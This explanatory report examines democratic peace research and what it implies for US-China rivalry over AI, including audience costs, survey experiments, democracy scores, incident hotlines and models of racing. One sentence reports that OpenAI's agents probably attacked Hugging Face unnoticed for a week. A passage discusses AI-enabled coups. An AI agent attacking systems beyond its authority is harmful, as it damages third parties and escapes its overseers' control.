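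In *Polities and Peace* (1995), Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found that pairs of democracies were no less likely than other pairs of states to fight each other before 1914, and became less likely to do so only after 1945. Their explanation was that most democracies then shared an enemy, the Soviet Union, which gave them a strong reason to settle their quarrels whatever their form of government.

Oneal and Russett found in *The Kantian Peace* that the benefits of democracy and trade were present many decades before the Cold War and continued after it. The early evidence is thin, since there were few democracies before 1914 and most of them denied women the vote. The years since 1991 are a better test of Farber and Gowa's argument, because democracies lost their common enemy yet did not start fighting each other. However, many kept the alliances they had built against the Soviet Union, so those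 alliances may still explain the peace.

### What might keep democracies from fighting?

Maoz and Russett's first explanation is shared norms. Democratic politicians are used to compromise and to losing without being destroyed, so they expect the same from another democracy, but they would not trust a rival that might exploit them. If norms matter, old democracies should fight each other less than new ones, because habits take time to form, and settle more of their disputes by agreement or with a mediator. Maoz and Russett found more consistent support for this explanation than for the one based on institutions. But they measured norms indirectly, by how long a political system had lasted and how much political violence the country suffered, and stable, peaceful countries may have other reasons to avoid war.

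Case studies support this explanation less well. In *Kant or Cant* (1994), Christopher Layne examined four crises in which democracies nearly fought, including the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when British and French forces met in what is now South Sudan. Layne reasoned that if norms had kept the peace, the governments should have avoided threats and the public should have favoured compromise. At Fashoda, however, Britain prepared for war, and France withdrew because it was weaker.

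Institutions may also slow a government down. A democratic leader has to win over legislators, officials and voters before going to war, which gives diplomats time to find a settlement. Voters can also remove a leader who fights a damaging war. If this is right, leaders with more checks on their power should have fewer disputes, parliamentary governments should be more cautious than presidential ones, and the age of the democracy shouldn't matter.

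In 1999, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues proposed a variant in which a dictator can keep his supporters loyal with money even after a defeat, but an elected leader has too many supporters to buy off and so depends more on winning. Democracies would therefore choose their wars carefully and fight them hard, making them unattractive targets for each other. This version also explains why democracies still attack weaker states. It predicts that democracies will win most of their wars, and they have won about three-quarters since 1815, according to Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's *Democracies at War* (2002).

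Fearon, whose bargaining model treats bluffing as a cause of war, suggested in 1994 that democracies may find it easier to make believable threats. This is because their leaders may face higher audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public threat. Suppose a leader values a disputed island at 10 but would never fight for it, and a bluff has an even chance of working. If he can back down without political damage, the bluff is worth 5 on average. If voters would punish him with a loss of 30, it is worth −10, so he doesn't bluff. His rivals can then take the threats he does make more seriously.

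If audience costs work this way, states should resist threats from democracies less often, and Kenneth Schultz found in 1999 that they did. But Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showed in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that many of the disputes in such studies contain no demand. When they counted only explicit demands, democracies were no more successful than other states. Audience costs are also dangerous, because a leader who has made a public threat may fight to avoid them.

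Open information could reduce bluffing even if no one makes a threat. A free press, public budgets and an opposition party let a rival see how strong a democracy is and whether it is united. Wars that begin because both sides expect to win should then be rare between democracies. Schultz interprets Fashoda this way in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001). Britain's opposition publicly supported the government, while France was divided over the Dreyfus affair, so both governments could see that Britain was more willing to fight. Layne explains the same crisis very differently, which shows how hard it is to test these mechanisms on single cases. Openness would do little about the commitment problem, which doesn't depend on secrets.

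Sebastian Rosato attacked nearly all of these explanations in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003). He found that democratic leaders were no more likely than autocrats to lose office after a costly or losing war, and that democracies could go to war quickly when they wanted to. The United States also helped overthrow or undermine elected governments, as in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in the early 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with trust between democracies.

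Branislav Slantchev, Anna Alexandrova and Erik Gartzke replied in 2005 that the theory describes tendencies, so individual exceptions can't refute it. American leaders may have acted secretly because they expected voters to oppose an open attack, which would support the idea that voters restrain them. But Rosato's examples still matter because the data behind Maoz and Russett's study include only overt acts, so they can't show whether democracies refrain from secretly sabotaging each other.

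### Markets, borders and hidden causes

Even if democracies avoid fighting each other, something else may cause both democracy and peace. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke proposed that markets are the cause. Rich countries gain little from conquering land, and open financial markets let a leader show resolve without using force, because threats drive investors away and his willingness to accept that loss shows he is serious. When Gartzke included financial openness, economic development and shared interests in his model, democracy no longer had a significant effect.

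In *The Democratic Peace*, Dafoe, Oneal and Russett reanalysed this and other challenges and concluded that the effect of democracy remains. They traced much of the disagreement to how researchers coded cases, filled in missing data and specified their models. They also rejected a claim that the effect had weakened as democracy spread, finding that pairs of democracies had become more peaceful. Oneal and Russett were defending their own earlier work, but the dispute shows that Gartzke's result depends on choices about which researchers can reasonably disagree.

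Settled borders could also explain both democracy and peace. Douglas Gibler argues in *The Territorial Peace* (2012) that states facing no threat to their land can manage with smaller armies and less centralised governments, which makes them more likely to become democratic. In his view, they also have less to fight over. If he is right, democracy is partly a result of peace, and settling territorial disputes would be a more promising way to prevent war than spreading democracy.

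Researchers can't randomly assign countries to be democracies, so they can never rule out every hidden cause. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Imai and Lo (2021) calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more prevalent in pairs of democracies than in other pairs to overturn the association between democracy and peace. By their measure, this association is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

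This reasoning comes from a 1959 defence of the evidence on smoking. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. If a hidden gene were entirely responsible for that difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Likewise, if other pairs of states fight 47 times as often as pairs of democracies, and some hidden hostility causes all the fighting, that hostility must be at least 47 times as common among the other pairs as among pairs of democracies.

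If a factor prevents conflict, what matters is how often democratic pairs lack it compared with other pairs. A factor that always kept the peace could explain a 47-fold difference if it were missing from 1% of democratic pairs and 47% of others. That requirement is less extraordinary than the 47-fold figure suggests, though no known factor prevents conflict so reliably. The required ratio also depends on the data and the kind of conflict. By the same reasoning, it would be only about eight for the disputes in Russett's table.

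Imai and Lo also tested the explanations that critics had proposed. According to the appendix to *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, financial openness was strong enough to account for the association only in the 1980s, and only for militarised disputes when using Gartzke's measure of democracy. With another measure, the 1980s data show no association between democracy and deadly disputes. Data on financial openness are missing for all of the 1950s. Markets may well contribute to peace, but they do not seem able to replace democracy as the explanation. The calculation reveals much less about Gibler's theory, because it assumes that any bias comes from a hidden factor and cannot rule out that peace itself makes countries more democratic.

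### Would voters attack another democracy?

Survey experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can randomly vary a country's political system in a story and keep everything else the same. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) described a country that was developing nuclear weapons to British and American adults and asked whether their own country should attack its nuclear sites. Some were told that the country was a democracy and others that it was not.

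| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 762 | 1,273 |
| Supported a strike on a non-democracy | 34% | 53% |
| Supported a strike on a democracy | 21% | 42% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 13 | 11 |

Respondents saw the democracy as less threatening and thought attacking it was more immoral. They did not expect an attack to do much more harm to their own country or to be less likely to succeed. This supports the explanation based on norms and trust more than the explanation that democracies avoid fighting each other because they are hard to beat. Johns and Davies, in *Democratic Peace or Clash of Civilizations?*, also found that British and American respondents were somewhat more willing to use force against dictatorships than against democracies, and later experiments found similar effects in other countries.

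In *Separate but Unequal*, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025) argue that American respondents are reluctant to attack a country described as a democracy because they imagine it as mostly white. To test this, they told some respondents only about the country's political system and others about its racial make-up as well.

Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed those data in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* and reached the opposite conclusion. Describing the country as a democracy reduced support for a strike by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when respondents did not know the country's racial makeup, and by 0.25 points when they did. The difference between these two effects could easily be due to chance. Race had no significant effect on support. In an earlier survey, only 16% of respondents thought a democracy was likely to be mostly white, compared with 6% for a non-democracy.

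Tomz and Weeks have an interest in defending their own finding, but they used their critics' data and followed the tests their critics had announced in advance. One result from a second, larger survey is less clear. The effect of democracy seemed to weaken when the country was described as mostly non-white, but a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Race may therefore explain some of the effect, but the data don't suggest that it explains most of it.

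An effect of 11 to 13 percentage points could matter a lot to a leader who needs public support, but it seems too small to explain why democracies almost never fight. More than four in ten Americans were still willing to attack the democracy. A president can also order a strike before most voters have heard of the dispute, so public reluctance restrains him only if he expects to answer to voters for the strike afterwards.

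## Does that finding apply when one rival is not a democracy?

The finding applies only to pairs of democracies, so it gives no reason to expect peace between the United States and China, which is not a democracy. Some restraints can still work on the democratic side of such a pair, though, and some autocracies have restraints of their own.

### How dangerous are mixed pairs?

If democracies almost never fight each other but fight about as often overall as other states, they must fight autocracies often enough to make up the difference. Suppose a region has five democracies and 15 autocracies, where each pair of autocracies carries one unit of risk and pairs of democracies carry none. Each autocracy faces 14 units from other autocracies, plus its risk from the five democracies. Each democracy faces risk only from the 15 autocracies, so its total matches an autocracy's only if each mixed pair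 carries 1.4 units, which gives every state 21. If democracies in this region instead fought about a fifth less than autocracies overall, mixed pairs would be no more dangerous than autocratic ones.

Gartzke and Weisiger (2010) cite substantial evidence that pairs of one democracy and one non-democracy have far more disputes than pairs with the same kind of government, but they question the usual assumption that this difference is constant over time. Rousseau, Gelpi and colleagues (1996), in *Assessing the Dyadic Nature of the Democratic Peace, 1918–88*, studied individual states instead of pairs and controlled for how satisfied each state was with the status quo. Once a crisis had begun, whether a democracy started the violence depended mainly on whether its opponent was also a democracy. But democracies also seemed less likely to get into crises, whoever the opponent was. If this holds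 today, American democracy may prevent some crises with China but would do little to stop Washington from using force in one.

Estimates differ partly because researchers measure democracy differently. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* used newer data to repeat Stuart Bremer's 1992 study. Changing the statistical model made little difference, but Bremer's finding that democracies are more peaceful towards all states did not hold for every measure of democracy.

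Arvid Raknerud and Håvard Hegre found in 1997 that democracies tend to join wars on the side of other democracies. This complicates the count of warring pairs made up of a democracy and a non-democracy, because each new ally adds another pair, even if it had no quarrel of its own with the enemy.

Similar governments may not be enough for peace. Ratner's *Checking in on Democratic Peace Part II* describes research that placed states on a continuous scale of democracy. Similar scores alone did little to prevent conflict, though pairs of strongly democratic states seemed more peaceful than pairs of strongly autocratic ones. So there is good evidence that the United States and China lack a protection that two democracies would have, but weaker evidence that they are in more danger than two autocracies would be.

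### Which restraints still work?

Shared norms can't help much, because they work only if each side expects the other to compromise. Elections and an independent legislature restrain only Washington. If Chinese leaders expected Congress to delay an American response, these restraints could even add to the danger by making a quick attack on Taiwan look more promising.

Openness is also one-sided, since Chinese officials can read American budgets and watch Congress argue, while American officials have to guess what China's leaders say in private. Ratner suggests that peace may depend on whether each government can understand how the other makes decisions. Chinese analysts could still mistake loud disagreement in Washington for weakness.

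According to the theory that elected leaders avoid wars they might lose, an American president has reason to be cautious, since China would be very hard to beat. But that caution depends on China's strength, so it would disappear if a president thought AI had made victory easy. Markets can also restrain a democracy and a non-democracy from fighting each other, though China limits the movement of money across its borders, which makes it harder for its leaders to show resolve by accepting financial losses. The explanation based on settled borders is the least reassuring, because the most dangerous dispute between the two countries is over Taiwan.

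### Dictatorships differ

Mark Peceny, Caroline Beer and Shannon Sanchez-Terry asked in *Dictatorial Peace?* (2002) whether autocracies of the same type also avoid fighting each other. No two military regimes and no two personal dictatorships had gone to war with each other since 1945. Single-party states had, as when China invaded Vietnam in 1979, but they had fewer disputes with each other than pairs of regimes of different types did. The researchers did not think this peace was as robust as the one between democracies.

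In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks, who later ran the survey experiments with Tomz, studied how dictators behave towards all states. She argued that a dictator risks punishment for backing down if powerful insiders can remove him. Rivals resisted threats from single-party regimes about as rarely as threats from democracies, but they resisted threats from personal dictators more often.

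In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Weeks sorted autocracies by whether the leader answers to other powerful people and whether he relies on civilians or soldiers.

| | Other insiders can restrain the leader | The leader rules personally |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Machine | Boss |
| Military | Junta | Strongman |

Machines started military disputes about as rarely as democracies did, while the other three types started them more often. Weeks argues that a leader is more careful when party officials can punish him for a failed war. A boss has less to fear, and his subordinates may not dare to give him bad news. Officers are more inclined than civilians to see force as normal and effective.

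For most of the period after Mao's death, China was close to a machine, with senior officials sharing power and leaders retiring on a fairly predictable schedule. Xi Jinping has weakened those limits. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader with allies in the other top posts. The party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces, in October 2025. Three months later the government announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia.

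Weeks judged personal rule partly by whether a leader personally controls the security forces and whether high office depends on his favour. By these tests China has moved towards personal rule, which is worrying if her results still hold. However, her data end in 1999, and outsiders don't know how far senior officials could still resist Xi. China also fought its last war in 1979, under a more collective leadership than it has now. Its deadliest clash under Xi, with India in 2020, killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese.

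### Would Chinese citizens hold their leaders back?

*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Bell and Quek, 2018) describes a Chinese version of Tomz and Weeks's experiment. Bell and Quek randomly varied the imaginary country's political system, whether it was an ally of China, and whether it was a major trading partner.

Support for joining a strike on a country's nuclear sites was 32.9% when the country was a democracy and 38.8% when it wasn't. That gap of about six percentage points is roughly half as large as those in Britain and the United States. An alliance with China reduced support by about as much as democracy did, but trade made almost no difference.

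Many Chinese people consider their own country democratic, so they might have understood the word differently from Americans. If that were hiding a larger effect, the gap should have been bigger among people with more foreign contacts, but it wasn't. It was 5.8 points among people who spoke a foreign language and only 1.2 among those who had been abroad in the past year.

Bell and Quek's result is a problem for the claim that public opinion explains the democratic peace. If people in an autocracy are also reluctant to attack democracies, their reluctance can't by itself explain why only democracies keep the peace with each other. The explanation would also have to depend on leaders needing public support, and Chinese citizens can't vote Xi out of office.

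*How 'Democratic' is the Democratic Peace?* casts some doubt on the effect itself. It compared Brazilian and Chinese respondents, and varied whether the United Nations had approved the use of force. Brazilians were less willing to attack a democracy, but the Chinese respondents did not appear to distinguish between democracies and other states once the researchers accounted for UN approval. In both countries, UN approval mattered more than democracy. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so neither could get approval to attack the other.

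The Chinese public could also push its leaders towards force. In five surveys summarised in Marginal Revolution's *China five surveys of the day* (2018), attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, especially among internet users and elites. In *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, Li and Chen (2018) tested how 5,375 Chinese adults reacted to empty threats and broken commitments, and found that they disapproved of both. A Chinese leader who had publicly threatened Taiwan might therefore lose public support by backing down, even without facing an election.

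But these views can change with how damaging people expect a war to be. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* found that reading about Russia's invasion modestly increased Chinese support for using force, and that also reading about the West's military response reduced it. Information about the military response lowered support for invading Taiwan but had little effect on support for milder military pressure. News of economic sanctions made a marginal difference.

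Parallel experiments found the fears that drive a security dilemma among the public in both China and the United States, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. Asking people to see the dispute from the other side could backfire when they felt that their country's identity or goals were under threat.

### How democratic are the main AI powers?

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) combines ratings from thousands of experts to score countries' democracy from 0 to 1. In its terms, an electoral democracy has free and fair elections, and a liberal democracy also has strong courts, equal civil liberties and a legislature that checks the executive. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair, while a closed autocracy does not let parties compete for control of the government. The table gives the 2025 results from *Democracy Report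 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

| | Category | Liberal democracy score |
|---|---|---|
| France | Liberal democracy | 0.80 |
| Netherlands | Liberal democracy | 0.77 |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | 0.74 |
| Japan | Liberal democracy | 0.73 |
| Taiwan | Liberal democracy | 0.70 |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | 0.69 |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.57 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 |
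| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 0.06 |
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 |

The American score fell from 0.75 in 2024, the country's largest one-year fall on this measure. V-Dem gives a plausible range of 0.51 to 0.62 for 2025, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole fall. V-Dem's categories are less reliable than its scores. Four of its five principal investigators call the lines between the categories arbitrary, and Canada counts as an electoral democracy with a score of 0.74, while Taiwan counts as a liberal democracy with 0.70.

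The United States and China remain a mixed dyad by this measure, but the American decline affects the institutions meant to slow a president down. According to Nord and colleagues, the measure of Congress's power to check the president fell by a third in 2025. The Pew Research Center notes that the measures for both Congress and the courts are at their lowest in more than 100 years. V-Dem reassesses the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score includes no new assessment of American elections.

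### If a country changes its system

If China became a stable democracy, the finding would apply to its relations with the United States, but the transition could be dangerous. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argue in *Electing to Fight* (2005) that countries with weak institutions are especially prone to war if they begin to democratise and stop halfway. Politicians have to compete for votes before courts, parties and a free press are strong enough to restrain them, and nationalism is an easy way to win support.

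Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson replied to Mansfield and Snyder in 2009 that democratising countries with weak states have hardly ever started a war. They traced the statistical result largely to a few wars involving the collapsing Ottoman Empire before 1914. Mansfield and Snyder defended their finding, but it rests on too few cases to be a strong basis for predicting what a democratising China would do. China also has a strong state, so the theory might not apply unless the Communist Party's fall also weakened the state.

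Democracy in one country can also alarm an autocratic neighbour. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, the second time just before the island's first direct presidential election. The Chinese government feared that voters would support leaders who favoured independence.

If the United States became an autocracy, its relations with China might not improve, since similar democracy scores do not reliably bring peace. It would also lose whatever protection against war shared democracy gives it with Japan and Europe. The risk of war worldwide could therefore rise even if war between the United States and China became less likely.

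### Should a coalition of democracies lead?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies should form a coalition to stay ahead in AI. The coalition would protect its chip supply, limit its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to gain military superiority, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for joining. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope that this could bring an "eternal 1991", a lasting period in which democracies have the upper hand.

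Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits. He thinks China would agree because it would know it could not win.

Democracies have rarely fought each other, so a coalition of democracies would probably not break down into war among its members. If China expected all the members to respond together, it might also see an attack on Taiwan as hopeless. But each member's rivalry with China would still be between a democracy and a non-democracy.

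The timing of Aschenbrenner's offer creates a commitment problem. China could not enforce the promise once the American lead was overwhelming, so it might attack before then. Aschenbrenner sees this danger, since he says he wants to avoid last-ditch attempts to sabotage Western AI. China would find it easier to believe an offer made while it could still retaliate or build rival systems.

Amodei's slogan would also sound like a threat in Beijing. China's leaders study the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 as a warning. In a leaked speech soon after he took power, Xi complained that nobody in the Soviet party had been man enough to resist. If a coalition used its lead to promote democracy, China's rulers could expect to lose their own positions as well as their country's influence. Leaders who believed that might accept a much higher risk of war than they would over trade or territory alone.

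China has rejected dividing AI development between democracies and autocracies. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies. China also disputes the label of autocracy. In 2021, just before President Biden's Summit for Democracy, it published a white paper that described its system as a democracy that works.

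Some Chinese objections are more personal. The researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's statements about China were a large part of his reason.

The official replies suggest that Beijing would describe a coalition as an attempt at containment, however its members explained it. But they don't show what China's leaders privately fear, and they serve its interests, since China would gain from easier access to chips. The coalition would also not be purely democratic in practice. In 2025 the United States agreed to support a huge AI data-centre campus in the United Arab Emirates, which V-Dem classifies as a closed autocracy. Amadori and colleagues add that the winner of an AI race might not remain stable at home, which would make its promises even harder to trust.

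### Could AI weaken restraint inside democracies?

Kant's citizens would have less reason to oppose a war if machines did more of the fighting. Research on drones offers some evidence for this. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke reported in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) that Americans in survey experiments were more willing to support an attack by drones than one that put ground troops at risk. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in 2011 that the prospect of conscription reduced support for war.

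American presidents have already cited low risk to their own forces as a legal argument for military action without Congress's approval. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that bombing Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that limits such action. One of its reasons was that American forces faced little danger. According to the Washington Post, the Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs.

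A war with China could kill thousands of Americans within weeks. AI is therefore more likely to make a limited first strike politically easy than to make voters indifferent to a major war, though a limited strike could still start a major war.

Voters can't object to sabotage of a Chinese data centre if they never hear about it. Governments already carry out covert cyberattacks, and advanced AI might make them cheaper and harder to trace, though this is a forecast and researchers haven't measured it.

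Faster warfare would leave legislators less time to act. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to inform Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and generally to stop using them after 60 days unless Congress approves. A contest between automated cyber systems could end before the 48-hour deadline. But Congress often fails to restrain presidents even when it has time. After the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against requiring the president to get congressional approval for further attacks.

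The most serious possibility, and the most speculative, is that AI could let a small group seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this could happen because leaders would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse illegal orders. Even without a coup, a president who could run large parts of the armed forces through AI would depend on fewer people. In Weeks's terms, he would be less like the head of a machine, whom others can restrain, and more like a boss.

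The same change could happen in China. If AI let Xi or a successor watch party officials more closely and replace them more easily, it would weaken the insiders who restrain a leader in a machine. No study has tested whether AI is having this effect in either country. If it did in both, each government would face a rival whose decisions depended more on one person's judgement and whose promises might not outlast that person.

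## What could lower the risk?

Rivals have little reason to rely on a promise if one of them will soon be strong enough to break it safely. The American and Chinese governments have promised each other very little about AI, so they have mostly avoided this problem. Researchers have proposed bolder measures, but many rely on promises that would be hard to check.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

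In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States gave up little by agreeing, since this was already its policy, and neither government offered the other a way to verify compliance.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on more when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, they decided to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump prefers that name for AI of any kind. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

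Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open up American AI to China. He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than most estimates.

In mid-November the channel was still not working, and the two governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, says it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share.

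Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to keep AI under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The account does not mention military AI.

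The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI that day but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

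The summit's written results had little to do with AI and war. In a joint declaration, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. APEC's leaders adopted a framework mainly about trade, and AI governance was among the summit's other priorities, according to The Standard's *Chinese Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes* (2026).

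| Commitment | Who has confirmed it | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions (2024) | Both governments | Who decides, and how to check |
| AI incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments | Triggers, agencies, information shared, starting date |
| Human involvement in military AI (November 2026) | Bessent | Which actions are "major", and how much involvement is enough |
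| "Joint guardrails" on AI (November 2026) | Trump | Content and timetable |

Bessent's wording could allow very different rules. He first referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". Sinking one patrol boat might not count as major, though it could start a war. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz) raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. When American forces hit about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, one officer checking them in turn would have had less than 90 seconds for each.

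### Would anyone believe a warning?

An incident channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack, but only if the government receiving a message has reason to believe it. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network and think there is a 20% chance that Washington sent it deliberately, but Washington tells them it was an accident. If Washington would say so after 80% of real accidents and 40% of deliberate attacks, their estimate should fall only to 11%. If it would lie after only 10% of deliberate attacks, their estimate should fall to 3%. An official who would retaliate at anything above 9%, as in the earlier example, would strike back in the first case but not in the second.

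A warning is most convincing when it arrives before the victim notices the attack, because a deliberate attacker would rarely reveal its own attack. But Washington can send an early warning only if American companies discover such incidents quickly and report them. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Better monitoring inside companies may therefore improve the channel as much as anything the two governments negotiate.

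A government can also refuse to take a call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have long worried that reliable crisis communications would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China's coast. If they still think so, they may not use these communications in a crisis.

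### Making an attack harder or less tempting

A communication channel between rival governments can correct a misunderstanding, but it cannot help much if one government correctly believes that the other is about to become far stronger. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial makes an attack likely to fail, punishment makes the attacker suffer for it, and reassurance persuades a state that it will be safe without attacking.

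Denial and reassurance can work together, and neither has to be perfect. In the earlier example, a government that saw a 50% risk of subjugation and a 50% chance that a strike would succeed would accept a 33% risk of nuclear war. If denial cut the strike's chance of success to 30%, the acceptable risk would fall to 23%. If reassurance instead cut the feared chance of subjugation to 30%, it would fall to 18%. Doing both would lower it to 11%. Further threats of punishment would probably add less, because the United States and China can already threaten each other with nuclear retaliation.

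Frelinger and Mueller rely mainly on denial. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy borrows from the steps that stabilised the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. It would not try to win or slow the race. A country that expected to survive its rival's AGI would have much less reason to start a war over it. Such resilience might therefore do the most good in whichever country is behind, although Frelinger and Mueller are advising the United States.

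However, resilience also protects a bid for dominance. Supporters of MAIM assume that Beijing is patient partly because it believes it could sabotage American projects as a last resort. If they are right, stronger American defences would make China less secure, and it might even attack before those defences were ready. The United States could reduce this danger by building them early, while few people in Beijing expect a decisive American lead.

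### Can the stronger state tie its own hands?

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States reassure other countries by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They see this as self-interest rather than a favour to China, because a preventive war would be very damaging to the United States even if it won. They also cite the Cold War, when Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a war.

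Governments could lower the risk of war by sending costly signals, which reveal their intentions or change their incentives by exposing them to losses. A government can commit itself with a public promise that would be damaging to break. It can also accept a loss immediately, for example by scrapping a weapon, or spread the loss over many years.

An expected shift in power weakens these signals. Suppose breaking a promise would do 20 units of harm to the United States through lost reputation and bring it a gain of 10 units. Even an aggressive government would then keep its word. If AI raised the gain to 100, an aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough and then break it. A peaceful government would make the same promise, so Beijing could not use the promise to tell which kind of government it faced.

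Patell and Guest also doubt that the loss of reputation would be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments could punish the United States only if they still had some power over it.

A foreclosure guarantee would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival, even if a later president wanted to. For example, hardware might prevent AI systems from gaining certain capabilities. But a country with far better AI might find it much easier to replace or bypass that hardware. The guarantee would have to withstand abilities that nobody had seen when engineers designed it, and Beijing would have to believe that it could.

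Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Their case is stronger if the rival has doubts. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that it would use it to destroy China's independence. Beijing would then see a 12.5% chance of losing its independence this way, and halving the third estimate would cut that to about 6%. If Beijing were certain of the first two points, the same reassurance would cut the chance from 50% to 25%, which might still frighten Beijing enough to risk a war.

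Restraint is therefore weakest when it is most needed. It could still be worth trying early, and it would not have to be permanent. If China expected to catch up within a few years, it would need to trust American promises only until then.

Mazarr proposes that both sides promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. India and Pakistan made a similar promise about nuclear sites in 1988, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those sites every January. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site, even during the fighting of May 2025. But both already had good reasons not to spread radiation across a shared border. A list of AI data centres would also be much longer. A state could break the promise through secret sabotage without anyone being able to prove it, and a state that feared subjugation would have the strongest motive to do so.

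### When would both sides hold back?

An agreement not to race is easier to keep if neither side gains by breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in their RAND work that a large enough shared danger can remove the temptation to race while the other side holds back.

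In the table's example, being first is worth 10 to a state and being second is worth −10. If both race, each has an even chance of being first. Both states also suffer the expected harm from an AI disaster. When the shared danger is small, this harm is 4 if one state races and 6 if both do. When the danger is large, the harm is 15 if one races and 20 if both do.

| What the two states do | Result for one state if the danger is small | Result for one state if the danger is large |
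|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 6 | −5 |
| Its rival races alone | −14 | −25 |
| Both race | −6 | −20 |

When the danger is small, each state races whatever it expects its rival to do, and both end up with −6. When the danger is large, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because it would lose 5 by racing alone. But if it expects its rival to race, it should also race. It should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so.

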